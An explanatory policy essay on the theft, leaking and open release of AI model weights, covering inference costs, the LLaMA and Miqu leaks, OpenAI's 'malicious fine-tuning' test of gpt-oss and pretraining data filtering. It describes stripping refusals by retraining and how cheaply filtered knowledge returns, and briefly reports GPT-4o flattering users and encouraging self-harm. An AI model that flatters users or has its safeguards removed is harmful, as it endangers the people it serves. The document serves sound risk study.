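Running a popular service can take far more compute than running one copy of the model. If 100 million people each had DeepSeek-V3 process 10,000 tokens a day, it would process a trillion tokens daily, and after 44 days it would have used as much compute as its training did. Epoch AI observes that inference over a model's lifetime often takes far more compute than training.

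The smallest unit of DeepSeek's own service uses about a sixth as many GPUs as training did. One group of 32 processes users' questions, and another of 320 generates the replies. DeepSeek uses this arrangement to answer many people quickly and efficiently, and someone who wants to run only a single copy doesn't need it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much compute a thief saves. Let *T* be the number of tokens the thief will process with the stolen model. Training and running the model would take as much compute as processing 3*D* + *T* tokens, and stealing it saves the 3*D*. The table uses DeepSeek-V3's figures, and its last column assumes that each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, as it might if the model reasoned at great length.

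| Tokens processed | Share of compute that theft saves | Share saved if answers take 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | More than 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 1 trillion | 98% | 31% |
| 444 trillion (ten times the training compute) | 9% | 0.1% |

If measured in money, the shares would be lower because inference uses the chips less efficiently, but the pattern would be similar. The table also leaves out the cost of the research, which a thief doesn't have to pay.

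The top row applies to a lone thief who wants answers to a few dangerous questions, for whom only the cost of one copy matters. A thief who sells the files doesn't need a GPU. The bottom row would apply only to a thief who wanted to run a large public chatbot, and that business would be hard to hide from the model's owner.

Most criminal groups are also near the top. A million fraudulent messages of 200 words each come to less than 300 million tokens. A group that used many AI agents to look for software flaws could use far more, because each agent may work for hours and reread a lot of code. The group might need several servers, but it would still save most of the cost of making a model.

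Whether the cost of running a stolen model limits a state depends on how the state plans to use it. A secret service planning a few cyberattacks needs to run only a few copies. A government that wants AI throughout its army, offices and industry has to pay for all the inference this requires, so its supply of chips limits it even if the weights are free. A state with that many chips could probably train a good model itself, and would steal one mainly to save time and learn the developer's methods.

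### When a stolen model is expensive to use

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses this difference to argue that stolen weights may become somewhat less valuable. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mostly by pre-training larger ones on more data. Reasoning models can also improve by using more compute for each answer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord considers what would happen if the compute for training frontier models stopped growing at roughly the level of GPT-5 while the compute for each answer grew a hundredfold.

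A thief would get the weights free but would still have to pay for the hundredfold increase in inference. For anyone using the model on a large scale, inference would then be nearly the whole cost, so theft would save little. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), adds that the saving would shrink over time, because the thief avoids only the cost of training a model at the old level, which had been falling about fourfold a year.

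The same reasoning applies to open weights. A free model that needs an enormous amount of compute to give a good answer is less useful to the public, and less dangerous in the wrong hands, than an equally capable model that needs little. The first model would also take longer to have a large effect. The chips used to train a model can later run many copies of it (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated "millions"), but if each copy needs a hundred times the compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

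Ord's October version makes an exception for people who need very good answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They can spend a lot on each answer. Heavier use of inference may increase the danger from them, because it lets them get the performance they need from weaker models, which are more numerous. In the table, the hundredfold increase hardly changes the top row, which includes many of the most worrying thieves. Ord's argument is therefore more reassuring about stolen models being used to build a rival industry than about terrorists.

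### How far inference can replace training

Whether a weaker model can make up the difference depends on the task. Epoch AI estimated how much training compute several methods could replace by using more compute per answer. A model can write out its reasoning, search through possible moves in a game, or answer a question many times and keep the best attempt.

| Task | Compute per answer | Training compute needed for the same performance |
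|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times as much | About a tenth |
| Reasoning in steps, or work that divides into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times as much | About a hundredth |
| Problems with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much | A thousandth to a ten-thousandth |

A developer can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each answer, by training a smaller model on more data or removing weights that contribute little. Epoch AI expected that 10 to 100 times more training compute could cut the compute per answer to a tenth or less. Companies with many customers have good reason to do this, because they pay to run the model every day after paying once to train it.

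Ord's earlier version suggests a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. The hundredfold increase in inference in Ord's example would then match about a 25-fold increase in pre-training. But performance often stops improving after a certain point, however much compute the user adds, and developers have to do new research to get past it.

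These limits also affect Ord's exception, because extra inference may help a thief more with hacking than with the weapons in Ord's example. Epoch AI found the largest gains only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can try a huge number of answers and discard the wrong ones. An attacker can often check an attack on software in a similar way, by running it on a test machine. Checking a recipe for a pathogen takes a laboratory, and a failed attempt may be costly. Epoch AI's estimate for ordinary language tasks also excludes those that need specific facts, because a model may not be able to work out a fact it never learned.

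It also makes testing before release harder. A developer that tests a model with little compute for each answer may miss what a determined user could get from it with much more. Ord recommends that evaluators assume a generous compute budget, and warns that laws based on training compute may not cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous when given more time to reason.

### When the extra inference goes into training

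Ord also considers the opposite case, in which developers use the additional inference to train the model. In one method, a developer gives a model a lot of extra compute so that it produces better answers than usual. The developer then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra compute, and repeats the process with the new model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look further ahead. After every 25,000 games, the developers trained the network to choose the moves that the search had found. The improved network then guided a better search. After 40 days and 29 million games, the full system was rated 5,185, far above the best human players, who were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055 and played like a professional.

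Someone who stole that network would have got professional-level play with almost no compute, because the developer had already run the 29 million games. If language models can improve in the same way, their weights will become more valuable to a thief. Ord was unsure that they could, because the process might soon stop producing gains or work only in fields such as mathematics. In October 2025 he knew of no company that had succeeded with it on a language model.

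Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial example. Moonshot used far more reinforcement learning than it had for Kimi K3, though it did not repeat AlphaGo Zero's whole procedure. Reinforcement learning itself takes a lot of inference. On one of Moonshot's own tests of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The number of weights stayed the same, so anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro should get the benefit of the additional training while paying about as much per token as they would to run K3.

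Developers are likely to use more inference both in training and in answering questions, so neither case will describe the future exactly. Using more inference in training would make internal models even harder for regulators to track, because a company could greatly improve its models without building a visibly larger one.

### Reproducing a model also gets cheaper

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop other developers from training an equally capable model, and doing so gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons. Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of each operation. An investment of *i* dollars gives performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts money into operations, *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and both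 improve over time.

In 2017, training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. The price of a given amount of AI computing was halving about every two years, and the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition was halving every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 each year. Language models also became much cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

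More recent estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gains from better methods alone at about sixfold a year. If the cost of matching DeepSeek-V3 fell fourfold to sixfold a year, the $5.6 million run of December 2024 would cost between $155,000 and $350,000 two years later. This is only an illustration, since it assumes a newcomer knows the latest methods and makes no expensive mistakes.

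Using models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This weakens Ord's argument over time, because a thief who can't afford a hundredfold increase in inference today may be able to afford it in two years.

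Smaller developers are already training models of DeepSeek-V3's size. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, built as part of a South Korean government programme for national AI models. Its developers planned about 70 days of pre-training on 512 B200s, or about 860,000 GPU-hours. That is less than a third of what DeepSeek needed, although each B200 is much faster than the H800s DeepSeek used. The similar size does not guarantee that the model is as capable as DeepSeek-V3.

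### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets everyone get better performance for the same money, including the companies already ahead. Suppose a small developer has $5 million and a leading one has $500 million. If training becomes four times more efficient, the small developer can do what would have cost $20 million before, but the leader can do what would have cost $2 billion, which is still a hundred times as much.

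In practice the leaders can do better than this. They have increased their spending faster than others, can hire more researchers, and sometimes design their own chips. They also publish less than they used to, so some improvements reach smaller developers only when employees change jobs or other researchers make the same discovery. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

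New dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first in the models of a few large companies. This supports the 2023 proposal's focus on those companies, but the proposal predicts that supervising them will contain the most severe risks only "for a time". Secondary developers reach the same abilities later, and eventually individuals can too. An open release or a leak of the weights removes this delay, because the recipients don't have to train anything.

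Being ahead is also less useful when performance has a natural limit. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress made little practical difference. A similar limit could apply to some dangerous abilities. Once a model can give a criminal a working method of attack, a better model adds little to the threat, and the leading companies' advantage no longer helps.

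The better model may still help defenders. The companies that have it can use it to find and fix software flaws before others find them with weaker models, if they learn of the danger early enough. Defence may be harder in biology, because even a much stronger model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for such abilities and be ready to restrict their spread, instead of relying on the leading companies to develop a defence in time.

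## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with outside researchers but tried to keep them from the general public. Within about a week anybody could download them, and Meta could not recall the copies. The case is a good test of whether a developer can reverse a model's spread, because Meta had ample money and lawyers and knew exactly which files had leaked.

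### A week of controlled access

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that few researchers could afford to train or run such models, which hindered work on problems such as bias and false statements. Meta would decide case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could have the weights. To prevent misuse, it also limited the licence to noncommercial research.

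On 3 March somebody posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people who download a file pass pieces of it on to others, so no single computer has to supply everyone. CyberScoop reported that a user asked Meta, on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add a torrent link. Meta said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". But The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* cites an engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's own and said they matched.

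Meta sent approved applicants a download link, and the leaker mistakenly left theirs among the files in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found the link and published it. Meta switched it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and published a program that fetched them from there. The four model sizes totalled 235 gigabytes, which Presser downloaded in 98 minutes.

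An approval process like Meta's becomes less secure with each person approved. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the files, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 recipients and a 1% risk from each, that is 63%. A developer can vet people more carefully, but it has to trust more people with the files if it wants more outside research.

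### Takedown requests, a Senate letter and Llama 2

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the model, and Hugging Face complied. In a public notice about one of Meta's requests, the user osanseviero wrote that the site was investigating, and invited both Meta and the person who had posted the material to comment.

Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March against Presser's program, which fetched the weights but did not contain them. Hundreds of other users had copied the program, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the affected user replied that copyright did not protect the material, GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action.

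Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. They argued that Meta should have expected the files to spread and that it seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and that they stop a few companies from dominating AI. The senators requested answers by 15 June but did not order Meta to do anything. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

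Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for research and many commercial uses. It kept publishing the weights of new Llama models until April 2025. The leak may have made the decision to publish easier by showing how eagerly outsiders would use the model, but it was probably not the main reason. Meta had said in March that it would keep its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023), and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

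### Mistral's leak in January 2024

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in much the same way. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users suspected that it came from Mistral because it used the company's prompt format. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, confirmed this within days. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

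The leaked model was old, but in most of the users' first tests it equalled or beat Mistral's strongest openly released model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch nevertheless did not ask for its removal, but suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". About a year later, the original page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, still offered the files.

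Both models remained available, although Meta tried to get some of the copies removed. Mistral did not try, and had less reason to because it was already building better models. Mistral had given the files to only "a few selected customers", so limiting access to a small group did not prevent the leak. In both cases the files seem to have come from someone with permission to have them, so better protection against hackers would not have helped. Offering only a hosted model would have prevented this kind of leak.

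### Why Meta could not recall the files

To recall a model, a developer has to delete every copy, because anyone with a surviving copy can make more. If the developer has an independent probability *q* of finding and deleting each of *n* copies, the probability that none survives is *q*ⁿ. With 1,000 copies, even a 99% chance of deleting each one gives the developer only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of deleting them all. Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA from his copy alone, and Meta had no way of searching their hard drives.

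The copies stay identical as they spread because torrent software checks each piece of a file against a hash, a short code calculated from the original, and rejects any piece that doesn't match. Deleting the post on 4chan would have removed one place to find the torrent, but people who already had the files could have kept sharing them.

LLaMA also runs without any contact with Meta, so Meta could not disable the leaked copies or even count them. Software companies sometimes make their programs check with a server before starting, which lets them disable stolen copies. If Meta had built such a check into its own program, users could have written another program without it, because the weights work in any program that performs the right calculations.

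Hosting sites can automatically block a known file by its hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash. People often alter weights for ordinary reasons. The leaked Mistral files were quantised, meaning the weights had been rounded to take up less memory. The smallest version was 25.5 gigabytes, or about three bits per weight. Another user converted the model back to a 16-bit format. The maker of *miqu 1 103b GGUF* then stacked three overlapping blocks of its layers (0 to 40, 20 to 60 and 40 to 80) to build a model with 120 layers instead of the original 80. Neither of these new versions would match the hash of a leaked file. A site could compare the weights themselves to find close relatives, but it would have to examine every upload, and this would work only on sites that cooperate.

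### Remedies after a leak

Takedown notices are quick and cheap. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law, websites are generally not liable for what their users post if they remove it promptly after a copyright notice, so they have good reason to comply without deciding who is right. Takedowns remove the copies that are easiest to find, but not torrents or private copies. Users can object. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* states that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has started legal action, so a developer that isn't prepared to sue may keep the material offline for only a couple of weeks.

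Copyright claims are uncertain because weights may not qualify for copyright. American copyright protects human expression, not facts, and a computer calculates the weights, largely from text that other people wrote. A developer could argue that its staff made many creative choices about the data and the design. No court settled the question in Meta's dispute on GitHub, since Meta apparently never sued. Even if a developer won in court, the ruling would bind only the people and companies within that court's jurisdiction.

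Contract claims work best against the leaker, who accepted the developer's terms. The prospect of damages may deter others, but an individual can rarely pay for the loss of an expensive model. Someone who got the files from a torrent never accepted those terms. Trade-secret law can apply to some people who knew the files were stolen, though the protection weakens once the secret is public. Legal threats are more effective against identifiable projects that want to stay within the law. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes one project that removed its modified Llama models from all the repositories it controlled after hearing from Meta.

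**Pressure on hosting sites** also tends to restrain law-abiding users more than malicious ones. A government could go beyond copyright and forbid sites to carry a dangerous model, which would make it harder to find and would stop well-known companies from building on it. Sites in other countries might ignore the ban. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that malicious users would take the leaked files anyway while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules. Stanford's researchers, for example, held back the weights of Alpaca, their fine-tuned version of LLaMA, while they consulted Meta.

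**Limits on hardware** apply to running the model, no matter who has the files. Computing power proved a weak constraint on using LLaMA, although Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge it would be the main one. Two days after the leak, a user reported running the largest version on one rented GPU for $1.50 an hour by storing each weight in 8 bits. A state can restrict chip sales or make cloud companies check their customers, but these measures would hinder large operations far more than a person who needed one GPU. Larger models need more hardware, which gives the authorities more to monitor, but even Kimi K3 runs on a single rented server.

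Watermarks help a developer find out who leaked a model. The developer slightly changes the weights in a different pattern for each recipient, then looks for the pattern in the leaked copy. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, although Mensch did not say whether the company used it to identify the source. In Meta's case, the forgotten download link could have served the same purpose, and Presser expected that Meta could match it to a name. Tracing a leak lets a developer cut off the person responsible and may discourage others. It cannot retrieve the files, and if a hacker stole them from an honest customer, the watermark would point to the customer.

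Together, these measures can make a leaked model harder to find and less attractive to reputable companies. They offer almost no protection against someone who already has the files and is willing to break the law.

### Evidence of harm

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, were sceptical, writing that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time but no cases had been documented. They excluded cheating by students and error-filled AI journalism because the people responsible did not intend harm.

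By June the senators could point to little actual misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca, partly because it gave false information. The senators also reported that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a letter in which a scammer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but they named no victim of such a letter. Their examples of malware, phishing and fraud involved ChatGPT, a hosted model with safeguards.

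The lack of reports is weak evidence that little happened, and it does not show that LLaMA was safer than ChatGPT. ChatGPT had far more users, and OpenAI could see what they asked, whereas nobody could monitor private copies of LLaMA. A fraudulent email also carries no record of which model wrote it. Later misuse of Llama models is hard to blame on the leak, because Llama 2 was free to download less than five months afterwards. Criminals who started after that would not have needed the leaked files.

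The benefits are just as hard to attribute to the leak. Alpaca appeared within weeks of LLaMA, and in April Together AI started a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data so that others could use it freely. Later, programs such as Ollama made it easy to run Llama and similar models on a home computer. Some of this work relied on models or methods that Meta had released deliberately, and approved researchers could have done more of it without a leak. The leak did let many hobbyists experiment months earlier than they otherwise could have. It may also have damaged trust, and Biderman warned that it would make companies less willing to share models with academics.

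LLaMA was also a weak model by today's standards. Users compared it to GPT-3, a 2020 model. It had not been trained as a chatbot, so it continued the text it was given and often ignored questions. Many early users thought it was useless until Presser found that Meta's sample program used poor settings and did nothing to discourage repetition. Better settings greatly improved the output. People may therefore underestimate what a leaked model can do when they first try it.

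Training the largest version, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 proposal suggested exempting models below 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much, so its rules might not have covered the model it used as an example of a leak. The leak is good evidence that weights can get out despite an approval process, but not that this is dangerous. Presser thought the benefits would far outweigh the harm, but expected that letting anyone experiment with such models might become dangerous at some point within ten years.

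A much more capable model would be almost as easy to copy. Kimi K3's files take up nearly seven times as much space as all four sizes of LLaMA combined, and they would take about 11 hours to download at the speed of Presser's download.

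## OpenAI's open-weight release of 2025 and the dispute over later ones

Meta lost control of LLaMA, but many developers publish their weights on purpose. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this release with an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o. When outsiders found that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because it could not delete other people's copies. OpenAI therefore had to judge before the release what others might turn the model into.

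### Retraining a model to be dangerous

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Developers can learn little from this about what the model could do if an attacker retrained it. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method "malicious fine-tuning".

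They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of between $1 million and $10 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This is a generous budget. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $8 million at DeepSeek-V3's price per operation, so an attacker near the top of that range could have rented enough chips for the original training run. The researchers also used OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods, which most attackers don't have.

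The researchers began by training the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer expert questions, including some about laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

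OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below "High" too. The researchers also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

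### Results in biology and cybersecurity

Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it would not answer, while the retrained version did better than the experts' estimated 20%. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientific papers often leave out. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's three other biology tests. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

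The retrained model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology. But on most of the tests, at least one of the others already matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was publicly available.

Retraining did little to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. On five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from the hacking itself. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker looking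 for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

According to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

### What the test could miss

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the three open-weight models they compared it with. Those models may therefore be more dangerous than their scores suggest, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was. Other limitations of the study make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers used simple tools and a fairly small set of training data that included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not put back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out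 before training. An attacker who improved on any of these points might make the model more capable of harm.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of one biology test that had overestimated the models' performance. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but says this did not change its conclusions.

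METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI measured the model but not whether the result should have stopped the release. METR also noted that the test did not cover a company better funded than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

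The comparison with o3 also became less reassuring over time. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3 scores 147. In April 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152. The index measures general ability, not skill with pathogens, but the developer of such a model could no longer treat o3 as an upper limit on its abilities.

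Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release with existing open models can let danger build up over successive releases. Suppose a developer may release a model if it is no more than 2 points more dangerous than the best one already available. Ten releases could then add 20 points, even if every developer followed the rule. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit, and METR could not examine OpenAI's.

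### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove the safeguards trained into it at little cost. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a model from learning dangerous material.

In the best-known attempt, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small language model, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

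O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models had much less knowledge of the unwanted subjects and no loss of ability in unrelated ones. When they tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not undo the effect of filtering either, although it quickly wore down circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

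This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but training a model this small for 10,000 steps isn't expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, but they expect finding good training material to be harder. The fairly harmless dataset they used, along with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous one would require rare expertise.

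Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models of proteins, which scientists use to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a virus. Developers often publish the weights of such models. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viruses, especially in the larger models, but hardly affected performance on other proteins. Someone who had the missing data could restore the performance of even the largest model for about $80. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* depends on how the attack is set up and may partly or wholly disappear.

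A more precise filter may work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data without its one harmful sentence. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Reteaching medicine to the token-filtered model took up to 13 times as many tokens as reteaching it to a model that had been made to "unlearn" the subject after training.

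The 7,000-fold figure measures how much the model failed to learn, not how much an attacker would have to spend. Rathi and Radford's largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, and it is unclear how their result would apply to a frontier model. They found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite with proteins. If Rathi and Radford's pattern holds for frontier models, filtering will protect the most capable models relatively less.

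*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid training a separate model for each kind of user. The developer labels the training data by subject, then trains a large core on general knowledge and small modules on sensitive subjects. Removing a module removes most of the model's ability in that subject. A developer could publish the core and give trusted users access to the complete model on its own servers. The published core would still behave much like a model trained on filtered data, so an attacker with the right material could presumably teach it the missing subject.

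Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no substantial difference in biology performance.

None of these methods prevents a user from giving the model the missing information. The *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included the relevant passage, which a search engine could supply. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied text. Filtering is also poorly suited to behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text, and to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much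 the same skills. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only increase the amount required. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats data filtering as one measure to combine with others.

### How far open models are behind

The measured lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones depends on what researchers compare, but it is much shorter than many years. If it were always that long, developers of open-weight models could wait to see which abilities proved dangerous and leave those out.

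| Open-weight models compared with the best closed ones | Epoch AI's estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models that run on one consumer GPU | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Models of any size | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Models of any size since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |

The estimate for a consumer GPU is longer because the strongest open models don't fit on one. That estimate is the most relevant for someone working alone at home, while the shorter estimates apply to anyone who can rent a server. The difference between three and four months means little, because a single release can change the average. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the same range.

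Converting test scores into months also introduces uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so an open model may be a few months behind an older closed model and much further behind the newest one. For example, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before Moonshot released K2.6, but three days after that release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored almost 7 points higher than K2.6. The margins of error are also several points wide.

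The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Public questions can end up in training data, and a company that wants a good ranking may tune its model for well-known tests. Distillation from closed models can have a similar effect if the student model copies the teacher's answers to common kinds of question without gaining its broader ability.

An average can also hide a large gap in a dangerous skill. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July 2026, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, released less than two months later, scored 100%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its limited skill was the main protection. All of these estimates compare released models, and the best models inside the leading companies are further ahead.

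Defenders who use the delay to prepare can fix many known software flaws in four months, but that is a short time to develop a vaccine or replace old hospital equipment.

### Washington and the Chinese models

Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from China. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reported that they were weighing a ban. *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, described the question as whether to limit the models' entry to the American market, and mentioned speculation that the government would control access to them instead of banning them.

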